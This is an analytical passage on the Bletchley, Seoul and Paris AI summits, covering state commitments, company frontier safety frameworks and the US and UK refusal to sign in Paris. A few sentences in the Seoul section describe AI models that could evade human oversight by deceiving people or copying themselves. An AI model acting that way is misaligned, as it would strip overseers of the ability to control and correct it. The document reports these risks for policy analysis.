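China had no part in the testing statement. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, the hosts of both summits invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Sunak attributed the testing agreement to the United States, the EU and other "like-minded" countries (Reuters, via Rappler). China's absence from the second day therefore does not show that it objected to governments testing AI models.

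Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, had argued for something similar on the first day. He called for a system of testing and assessment and offered to help draw up a global framework for governing AI, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). *We will work with global community on AI*, an article that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduced the following week, called for an industry with "strict risk controls". Both statements are compatible with the norm, but neither mentions catastrophe, and China could have meant controls of many kinds.

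Wu also told the summit that countries of every size "have equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this to refer to American limits on exports of advanced chips, which the United States had tightened on 17 October. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that experts disagreed about how much China's signature was worth. Drexel thought that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together at Bletchley would "miss the forest for the trees". He suggested that China might be worried about advanced AI, or might hope that talking about safety would give it time to catch up.

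Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 without good relations, and he thought the United States and China could likewise cooperate on a narrow common interest. The comparison supports the possibility of an agreement, but it is little help in judging the Declaration, which, unlike the nuclear treaty, was not binding and required China to give up nothing. Drexel's point about motives is hard to settle for the same reason, since a government could have signed whether it was sincerely worried or playing for time.

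China's signature still caused Sunak some political trouble. Liz Truss, his predecessor, had criticized him for inviting China at all, and he answered that no serious AI strategy could leave out the leading AI powers. He evidently regarded China as a critical state, and he accepted a weaker, or at least vaguer, declaration as one of the concessions needed to include it.

### The leaders' declaration in Seoul

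The second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, was smaller and partly virtual. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of the ten countries behind the testing statement, together with the EU, adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The leaders wrote that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "inter-related goals" and that they wanted to address a "broad range of risks". They did not use the words "catastrophic" or "severe", or mention weapons or human control.

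On the role of states, the leaders supported existing efforts to create or expand safety institutes and advocated frameworks, "including risk-based approaches", that would foster "safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems". On frontier AI in particular, they wrote about companies. They recognized the "particular responsibility" of organizations that develop and deploy it and noted the safety commitments that 16 companies had made at the summit. They did not repeat what the same governments had said the previous November about their own responsibility for overseeing frontier models.

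The states were more practical in an annex on the science of AI safety. They planned to share information about the capabilities and risks of models, monitor safety incidents and build tests together, and they aimed to create a network of institutes. But they described safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", which treats it as a means to responsible innovation rather than an end in itself.

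*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives and politicians talk about the technology, treats Seoul's explicit addition of innovation to the agenda as an early sign of the later turn away from safety. The evidence partly supports this. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said when opening the summit that it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity", and Allen and Adamson thought the complaint that new topics had diluted the safety agenda had "some merit". But the Bletchley signatories had already endorsed a pro-innovation approach and devoted their first paragraphs to the benefits of AI. Seoul raised innovation from a consideration to a goal with the same standing as safety. The next day, ministers from a much larger group of states issued a statement that covered extreme risks at greater length than any of the earlier texts.

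### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the statement at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May. It has sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and the safety section is the longest. Paragraph 1.2 contains the clearest expression of the frontier risk norm in any of the four texts. In it, the ministers wrote, "We recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks", and applied this to the design, development, deployment and use of frontier models in their own jurisdictions.

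At Bletchley the signatories had said they would build policies, but in Seoul the ministers described managing these risks as "our role", part of what governments are for. That wording comes close to the language of a norm, though it is milder than Teo's "obligation". The ministers set no date for having a framework.

The states also limited the promise to "commercially or publicly available" models. Governments therefore took on no role towards military systems or models that a company keeps for its own use. In September 2026, campaigners were still asking governments to include company models kept for internal use.

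In the next sentence, the ministers adapted language from the testing statement. The ten countries at Bletchley had recognized an "increasing role" in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The 27 in Seoul recognized an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" where models developed in their jurisdictions could pose severe risks. Promoting evaluations is a smaller role than seeing that they are undertaken, but India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and a dozen others that had not taken part in the testing statement now accepted a version of it.

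Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 describe what a severe risk could be. Paragraph 1.3 covers models that could help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The ministers connected this danger to existing law by citing the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. A government that ignored AI's contribution to this danger would therefore have to justify itself under rules that already bind it.

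Paragraph 1.4 concerns models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers wrote of a "capability or propensity" to do this. Capability is what a model can do if asked, and propensity is what it tends to do unasked, so the ministers were considering more than misuse by people. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models". A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what people intended.

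The Bletchley negotiators had removed the line about AI systems that seek influence and reduce human control. Six months later in Seoul, ministers from most of the same countries agreed to a longer and more technical description of a similar danger. News reports immediately covered it. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) mentioned AI's "ability to dodge human control" in its opening sentence and described safety as "front and centre" of the two-day summit.

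The ministers' statement had less legal support on loss of control than on weapons. The ministers cited no law in paragraph 1.4, and none of the conventions in 1.3 covers a model that escapes its developer's control. They proposed to prevent such an escape by working with developers on safeguards, and they noted that governments still needed more evidence about models that act on their own.

Seoul's list of severe risks is also shorter than Bletchley's. Cybersecurity, which the Declaration names first among its concerns, does not appear in the Seoul statement, and the paragraph on weapons covers only non-state actors. The ministers left the list open by writing that severe risks "could" include the dangers listed. They planned to work out thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit.

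The two host governments emphasized different parts of the result. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", in which the world would take concrete steps to become more resilient to AI's risks. Lee said that the 27 nations and the EU had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance, and then discussed low-power AI chips. Both descriptions are accurate. The ministers had also promised to support small businesses, retrain workers and share AI's benefits with developing countries, and a government could sign for those reasons without caring much about paragraph 1.4.

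### Why Seoul was the high point

The Bletchley signatories used the word "catastrophic" to describe the risk, while the ministers in Seoul used the weaker "severe". But the ministers described dangers that researchers can test for. A laboratory can check whether a model copies itself to another computer or helps a novice through the steps of making a pathogen, whereas governments could argue for years about whether it has the potential to cause a catastrophe. The two texts are about equally strong on whether the risk is real, because the Seoul statement's greater detail makes up for its weaker wording.

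Seoul went clearly further than Bletchley Park on the duty of states. The Bletchley signatories used their strongest wording about responsibility for developers and only briefly promised policies of their own. The ministers at Seoul reaffirmed the responsibility of developers, but they put their own role first and said it included frameworks for managing risk, outside evaluations and, with others, a definition of what counts as severe risk.

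The Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement are harder to compare on the claim that states should act together. The Declaration has the better argument, that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature" and so best addressed through cooperation. The ministers in Seoul had more specific plans, including common testing guidelines and the thresholds. But China did not sign, as The Independent reported, although it attended this time. The British press release gave no reason for China's absence from the list of signatories. Ritchie and colleagues add that China did not rule out joining later agreements.

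The Seoul Ministerial Statement went furthest of the four texts, because it is the only one in which a large group of governments described managing the risks of frontier AI as their own role. This was probably possible because the ministers had an interim scientific report that had not existed at Bletchley, several governments had begun to build safety institutes, and the ministers could draw on wording that the United States and its allies had already approved in the testing statement. China's absence may also have helped, though that is a guess.

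The Seoul text was a high point more for what it said than for who accepted it. The norm needs both the United States and China, but only the United States accepted the words "our role". The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the four texts that both countries accepted, and it committed them to much less.

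## Did Bletchley and Seoul amount to a norm cascade?

By number of countries alone, the summits fell well short of a norm cascade. The Bletchley Declaration was signed by 28 countries, about 15% of the UN's 193 members, but a norm usually needs support from a third of states before it cascades.

Six months later, 27 countries signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 25 of which had also signed at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign again, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. Ireland's absence probably matters least, because the European Union signed both texts. Counting every EU member as a signatory gives 49 states at each summit, about a quarter of UN members. Even this generous count is below a third, and it did not rise between the summits. Support for the landmine ban, by comparison, roughly doubled in the seven months after it reached a third.

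The smaller group behind the testing statement did not grow either. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

### The states that host frontier developers

Counting UN members may be the wrong test for this norm. In September 2024 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governing frontier AI could mean focusing on five to ten of the world's largest companies. He noted that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many of the steps in making advanced AI chips and models have only one to three companies each.

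By that measure the summits did well. The twenty companies that eventually signed the safety promises governments arranged at Seoul are based in just six countries: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. All six countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and all but China signed the Seoul statement.

This is a good argument that the norm could work without wide adoption, but it doesn't show that there was a cascade. In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, critical states matter partly because others follow them, and few did. If the states that matter are those that host frontier developers, losing China at Seoul also outweighs gaining Mexico and New Zealand. A norm addressed mainly to six governments might never need a cascade, much as a handful of exporting countries can control a dangerous technology by agreeing among themselves. But each of the six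 would then have to do something about the risk, and the other signatories would have to notice if it did not.

### Who sought whom

The hosts chose the guests at both summits, so the number of signatures partly reflects how many governments they invited. The UK government described the countries at Bletchley as "leading AI nations" that Britain had convened. A government that accepts an invitation and signs a text has responded to persuasion, which is typical of a norm's first stage. Uninvited governments asking to join would be better evidence of a cascade.

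After the summit, 165 UN members remained outside the Declaration. The UK government has recorded one later accession, by New Zealand on 23 October 2024. Judith Collins, the minister responsible, did not say whether New Zealand had asked to join or Britain had approached it. New Zealand had already signed the Seoul statement that May, so it was already involved in the summit process.

In the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Collins predicted that "important safety standards and pressure will be applied on the international stage" and said she was proud that New Zealand was part of global efforts towards responsible AI. This resembles the wish to belong that drives a cascade, but Collins did not mention frontier models or catastrophe. She valued the Declaration as an agreement that "affirms the potential that AI offers", and announced a consultation on a national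 strategy to encourage greater use of AI. New Zealand, the one government that joined late, seems to have been attracted by responsible AI in general.

### The pledge on risk thresholds

A threshold is a point fixed in advance at which a developer must take extra precautions. The American executive order of 2023 and the EU's AI Act already set thresholds for the computing power used in training, above which a model received closer scrutiny. Regulators use computing power as a proxy because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

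At Seoul the ministers set themselves the harder task of identifying the level at which a model's risks would be severe if its developer took no precautions, and defining the capabilities that could create such risks. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit in February 2025. The UK government announced the plan as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. Donelan, the British technology secretary, assigned companies to set the limits beyond which they would not release a model, and countries to decide where risks became severe. Belfield expected later summits to turn such agreements into common standards, comparable to the early safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

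Much of the follow-up went through the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. It opened a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* in the summer of 2024 and extended the deadline to 1 October. Over the same months, OECD staff and academic researchers surveyed 166 experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. It was published on 29 August 2025, more than six months after the Paris summit.

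The Centre for Future Generations, in *AI risk thresholds*, had urged governments to adopt interim thresholds at Paris and improve them later, because waiting for mature science would leave the public unprotected. As far as the OECD's accounts show, governments brought no common proposal. The OECD and the British safety institute organized an expert session at a satellite event. The OECD's description of the session, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, presented the subject as "an ongoing international conversation" about whether thresholds could be useful. Nine months earlier the ministers had taken their usefulness for granted. The OECD's examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* came from Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, so by then companies had written thresholds but governments had not.

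Governments had kept the part of the pledge that required consultation. They had also been careful at Seoul to state only an ambition, and the survey suggests that the science was difficult. Still, in a cascade, states that have adopted a norm press one another to live up to it, and none of the 27 countries that had named a task and a date seems to have faced any consequences for missing the date.

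### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists eight promises. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and explain how it would stay below them. If no precaution could keep the risks below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it was meeting these commitments.

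The companies kept the main decisions for themselves. They would choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model had crossed one. A company could keep its promise by setting the threshold so high that no model would reach it. As a partial check, companies had to explain their thresholds and give examples, and outsiders were supposed to be able to tell when a model had breached one. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly gave their reasons.

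In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would have to accompany it. David Zapolsky of Amazon called the commitments the culmination of several years' effort "to establish global norms". Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, was encouraged that industry was concentrating on "the most pressing concerns", among which he listed misinformation, data security and bias. The ministers' list of severe risks the next day contained none of these.

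### How many companies published frameworks

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models, compared three companies' frameworks in August 2024. By March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve, although xAI's was only a draft. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which were among four companies that signed after the Seoul summit. The British government had last added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, three days before the Paris summit opened.

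The spread of frontier safety policies resembles a cascade more than anything else that followed Seoul. Within months, and with a public deadline to encourage them, the practice spread from a few companies to most of their main competitors. But it spread among companies, while the frontier risk norm concerns states. The spread also stopped. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report that the number of companies with policies was still twelve in December 2025, and conclude that eight of the twenty signatories had broken their promise. The table draws on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

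| Home country | Published a framework | Had not done so |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarized its existing rules without dealing specifically with severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Publishing a framework fulfilled only part of the promise. In a review nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), which tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept theirs. Meta was one of them, although it had published a framework.

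Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to test models before release, and five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. So the idea of testing for danger had spread beyond the Seoul signatories. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 13 Chinese developers in which only three had published their test results.

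### How strong the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores cover what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so missing science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

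The frameworks are weakest in some of the areas that mattered most at Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Neither governments nor companies had defined the term their promises depended on. The median score for precautions against loss of control was 6%, because most companies described research they intended to do. Most wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would do so "as appropriate".

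Some companies later weakened their frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had treated an AI system that doubled the pace of AI research as a warning sign, but the next version of its framework removed the figure. That version also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors had already released. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The Seoul text's only condition for changing course was that companies justify the change, so they did not meet it if they gave no justification.

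Anthropic met that condition with a larger change in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its policy, it dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures proved inadequate. It explained the decision at length, citing a collective action problem in which a company that stops alone bears all the losses while its competitors carry on and the danger remains. Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, in which case it would also press the US government to regulate. METR's policy director called the new version "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks, and worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions since then, up to 3.4.

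The change is hard to reconcile with the promise at Seoul, which did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's reasoning still supports part of the frontier risk norm. If no company can stop alone without falling behind its competitors, only governments can make all of them stop, and a government whose companies compete abroad needs other governments to do the same.

Other changes went in the opposite direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta from sixth to fourth, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it tests more widely and works with various outside testers. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral came last. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and grades companies on much more than their frameworks, so its rankings are only a rough guide to compliance with the Seoul promises.

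Legislators have done more than the companies to strengthen the frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, who can meet them by following a code of practice that requires a framework. Since January 2026, large developers in California have had to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. These laws make voluntary promises enforceable, but only in a few places. Because a Californian developer is held to its own framework, it can also reduce its risk of a fine by writing a vaguer one.

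### A club agreement

The summits could have produced shared words without a shared meaning. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) looked for this by measuring which terms tended to appear within 15 words of each other in AI policy documents that the EU, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with health in the European documents, robustness in the American ones, and stability in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang concluded that the three use the same vocabulary to govern different things: the EU a product to certify, the United States a system to optimize, and China a part of society to keep in order.

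This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The documents cover AI in general, from hiring software to online content, and a law on product certification will mention safety alongside health. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the Chinese results would differ from the others even if officials had the same worries. The study also can't show what governments meant by catastrophic harm from frontier models. Zhang and colleagues note that in September 2024 Chinese standards bodies listed weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI. Those risks were close to the severe risks described at Seoul.

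"Shared vocabulary" is therefore a fair description of the outer circle, where New Zealand could join a declaration on catastrophic risk mainly for the sake of responsible AI, but it understates what the inner group did. Its members planned to build tests together, which requires some agreement on what to test for. They had chosen one another and offered no procedure for other countries to join.

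Bletchley and Seoul produced a club agreement with a looser declaration around it, not a norm cascade. The norm had norm entrepreneurs, a written text and the support of most of the critical states, but it had not reached its tipping point. A club can be effective if its members hold one another to the terms, and the missed deadline on thresholds suggests that they did not. A club also depends heavily on whoever convenes it. The hosts had set the agenda at both summits, and France would set the next one.

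## What changed at the Paris summit, and why did the US and UK not sign?

France continued the summit series but changed its purpose. It named its meeting the AI Action Summit, where Britain had used the name AI Safety Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that "action" meant adopting AI. The Paris summit was also larger. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, attended on 10 and 11 February 2025, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries.

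Five working groups prepared the meeting, covering public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was now one subject within the group on trust. More than 700 stakeholders took part in the groups, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, and the organizers consulted 800 companies and civil society organizations. The organizers reported that people around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI, and they hoped to move AI "from science fiction to reality".

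The largest announcements were about investment. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies had pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission would provide the rest.

Catastrophic risk had almost no place in the official programme. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news article about a draft of the summit statement, reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had recently dismissed such risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Yet a week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred others had published the first full International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that began at Bletchley. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh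 recalls that the organizers put discussion of the report in a back room, and that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. CSIS notes that the same companies showed new products on the main stage.

### What the signatories kept from Seoul

The Élysée published the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. The word "safe" appears mostly in lists, beside "ethical", "secure" and "inclusive".

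The signatories gave safety one three-sentence paragraph in the Paris statement. They wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which is the statement's only mention of risk and concerns disinformation.

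| Subject | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris signatories, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Risks to the integrity of information |
| Role of states | To "establish frameworks for managing risks" | To take part in "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" |
| Testing of frontier models | To promote credible outside evaluations | Not mentioned |
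| Thresholds for severe risk | To develop proposals before the Paris summit | Not mentioned |
| Acting together | Common work on testing and thresholds | A UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel |

The Paris signatories kept only one of the norm's three claims, the one about cooperation, and only in a general form. They endorsed joint work on AI through more international bodies than the Seoul ministers had mentioned, but no longer connected that work to frontier models or severe harm. They also did not mention the missed deadline on thresholds.

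The signatories of the Paris statement still called the earlier summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety. A government that wanted to bring back the Seoul language could cite that sentence, but nothing in the statement would show that anyone still had a duty to act.

### The leaked draft

Transformer published the draft, dated 30 January, in the week before the summit. The draft's paragraph on safety matches the final one word for word. Most of the rest also matches, apart from details such as the number of participating countries, which the drafters had left blank.

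A third version, which the Council of the European Union sent to its members on 7 February, differs slightly in substance. In it, governments wrote that they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, while in both the leaked draft and the final text they only took note of discussions in other forums. The final statement does not mention the map, which was the work of the governance group. Singh and Verdier, the group's Indian and French chairs, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states had met with companies, civil society groups and international organizations for seven months to prepare the map.

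Officials had thus settled what the statement would say about safety at least eleven days before the summit ended, so leaders did not weaken the safety language through bargaining in Paris. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU members had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February.

Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on a text without references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The draft of 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump returned to office, already left out existential risk. It did mention the environment and the United Nations, and both stayed in the final text. If the Americans did make these demands, France rejected the two that would have changed the draft.

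People who worked on AI safety disliked the draft. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British safety institute, told Transformer that it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei later called the summit a "missed opportunity".

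### How many countries signed

The final list of signatories on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list of 11 February has 73 entries, but it includes organizations such as the OECD and the software company Hugging Face, and it lists Estonia twice. Without the organizations and the duplicate, it has 57 countries. The Canadian list adds one country, Cambodia.

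News reports gave other totals. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* counted 60 signatories "so far", CSIS 61 countries and regional blocs, Climate Action 63 signatories, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* 64. Some of the differences depend on whether the writer counted regional bodies. Timing probably matters too. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée said on the day that more countries could still sign. Neither official list has more than 58 countries.

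Fifty-seven UN members, about 30% of the total, signed the Paris statement, as did the Vatican, which is not a UN member. That was up from at most 49 UN members at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Paris statement no longer expressed the norm.

China signed in Paris, although it had not joined the Seoul agreements. Six countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Paris lists: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several Bletchley participants besides the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, but a country's absence could also mean that its government sent nobody with authority to sign. Only the British and American decisions attracted much attention.

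### The American refusal

US Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit on its second day. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying "I’m not here this morning to talk about AI safety" before adding that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. According to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), his first two points were that American AI should remain the "gold standard" and other countries' first choice, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it’s taking off". He also wanted AI free of ideological bias, and he promised that it would make workers more productive and better paid instead of replacing them.

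CSIS reports that Vance accused the EU's Digital Services Act of pushing American companies towards censorship, and said the EU's data protection rules made it too complicated for small firms to sell in Europe. He left before von der Leyen spoke.

He also questioned the motives of companies that ask for safety rules, since large incumbents often benefit when regulation keeps out new competitors. Critics of the 2023 campaigns had raised the same suspicion about the leading laboratories. In *The Paris AI Summit*, a commentary on Oxford University's AI ethics blog, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green take the point seriously but doubt that the Trump administration would act on it, because the administration was retreating from antitrust enforcement.

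Vance did acknowledge one danger. According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spying and propaganda, and that his government would block such efforts. His remedy was to protect American technology. This concern overlaps with the Seoul ministers' worry about misuse, but they were thinking of non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons rather than rival governments.

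None of this was an official reason for refusing to sign. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its decision, so the reasons in circulation are inferences of varying quality:

- Vance stated his objection to heavy regulation himself, but the Paris signatories had not proposed any.
- CSIS reports, without naming a source, that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This fits the text well, since those words are in its title or its priorities.
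- The demands that *The Times* reported would explain the refusal too, because France left the environment and the United Nations in.

Objections to the statement's safety content are unlikely to explain why the US and UK did not sign. The statement contained so little about safety that even a government hostile to the subject could have signed without accepting any new obligation.

### The British refusal

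A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, first told reporters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest, which did not explain why it rejected this declaration. The government then told the *Financial Times*, according to CSIS, that the declaration "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

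Both complaints are accurate. On governance, the statement mostly lists other organizations' efforts. It contains nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or the testing of models that might help with either. A footnote in the Élysée's version limits the statement to civil uses of AI. According to the footnote, the earlier summits had the same limit. Ministers in Seoul still discussed chemical and biological weapons.

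Tasioulas and colleagues suspect that Britain had other reasons, namely that it wanted to align itself with the United States and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. Before the summit, Bradley had advised Britain to consider refusing if the Americans did, which gives this view some support. Britain may have refused both because the text was weak and because the United States had refused, and it is not clear from the public record which mattered more to Starmer.

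Even if the UK's stated reason was only an excuse, British officials presumably expected other governments and their own public to find "too little on security" respectable. Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, similarly said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", a remark Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes with approval. Vance, by contrast, apparently saw no need to justify leaving safety out.

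The US and UK refusals to sign are weak evidence that either country had rejected the frontier risk norm, because the statement hardly contained it. The two countries also had different objections. The UK wanted more about security, while the US apparently wanted less about inclusion, the environment and the United Nations. Because the statement contained so little of the norm, France and China did not reaffirm it by signing. Vance's speech is better evidence of the US position than the refusal to sign. He did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he told world leaders that governments should worry more about regulating too much, which is close to denying that they have a duty to manage the risk.

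### Why the agenda moved

DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) links the shift to new leadership in Washington and Brussels, and to a wider belief among governments that AI could revive slow economies. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and issued his own to "enhance America’s leadership".

France chose the summit's theme while Biden was president, so Trump's return to office does not fully explain what changed in Paris. Ministers in Seoul were already calling the next meeting "the AI Action Summit in France" when they made their pledge on thresholds in May 2024, almost six months before the American election. The governance group had also been at work for months before Trump took office. His return explains Vance's speech and probably the refusal to sign, and it may have encouraged other leaders to talk less about risk.

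The timing also counts against Chinese competition as an explanation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to the best American models at a much lower cost, on 20 January 2025, ten days before the date on the leaked draft. R1 gave European leaders a reason to think they could still catch up, but it came too late to have shaped the programme. It could as easily have strengthened the case for discussing safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites DeepSeek's success as a reason to bring China into talks on security, and notes that Chinese experts came to Paris calling for cooperation on AI risk.

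Europe's worry about its own competitiveness was older and deeper. Macron told the summit that Europe would "simplify" its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". The EU also dropped a planned directive on liability for AI harms, which American businesses had criticized. Tasioulas and colleagues attribute this partly to American pressure, including the threat of tariffs. That pressure may have affected the timing, but the Commission was raising €200 billion for AI and had its own reasons to reassure investors.

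Developing countries' demands best explain what went into the statement. India co-chaired the summit, and the guest list was more than three times as broad as Bletchley's. The signatories promised to narrow digital divides and help poorer countries build AI capacity. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India were among the nine founding members of a new platform for public interest AI. But these demands do not explain why the statement dropped the earlier language on catastrophic and severe risks. India, Kenya and Nigeria had all accepted that language at Bletchley and Seoul, and ministers at Seoul had also promised to share the benefits of AI, so one text could cover both subjects.

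France's interests as host explain the summit's name, guest list and main announcements, and they predate the events of January 2025. French organizers hoped the summit would attract investment to Europe's AI sector, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Macron used it to present France as Europe's leader in AI and to advertise the country's nuclear power to companies looking for electricity. A summit about catastrophic risk would have suited these aims poorly. The summits had no permanent secretariat or fixed agenda, so a host was free to change their focus.

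### Those who welcomed the change

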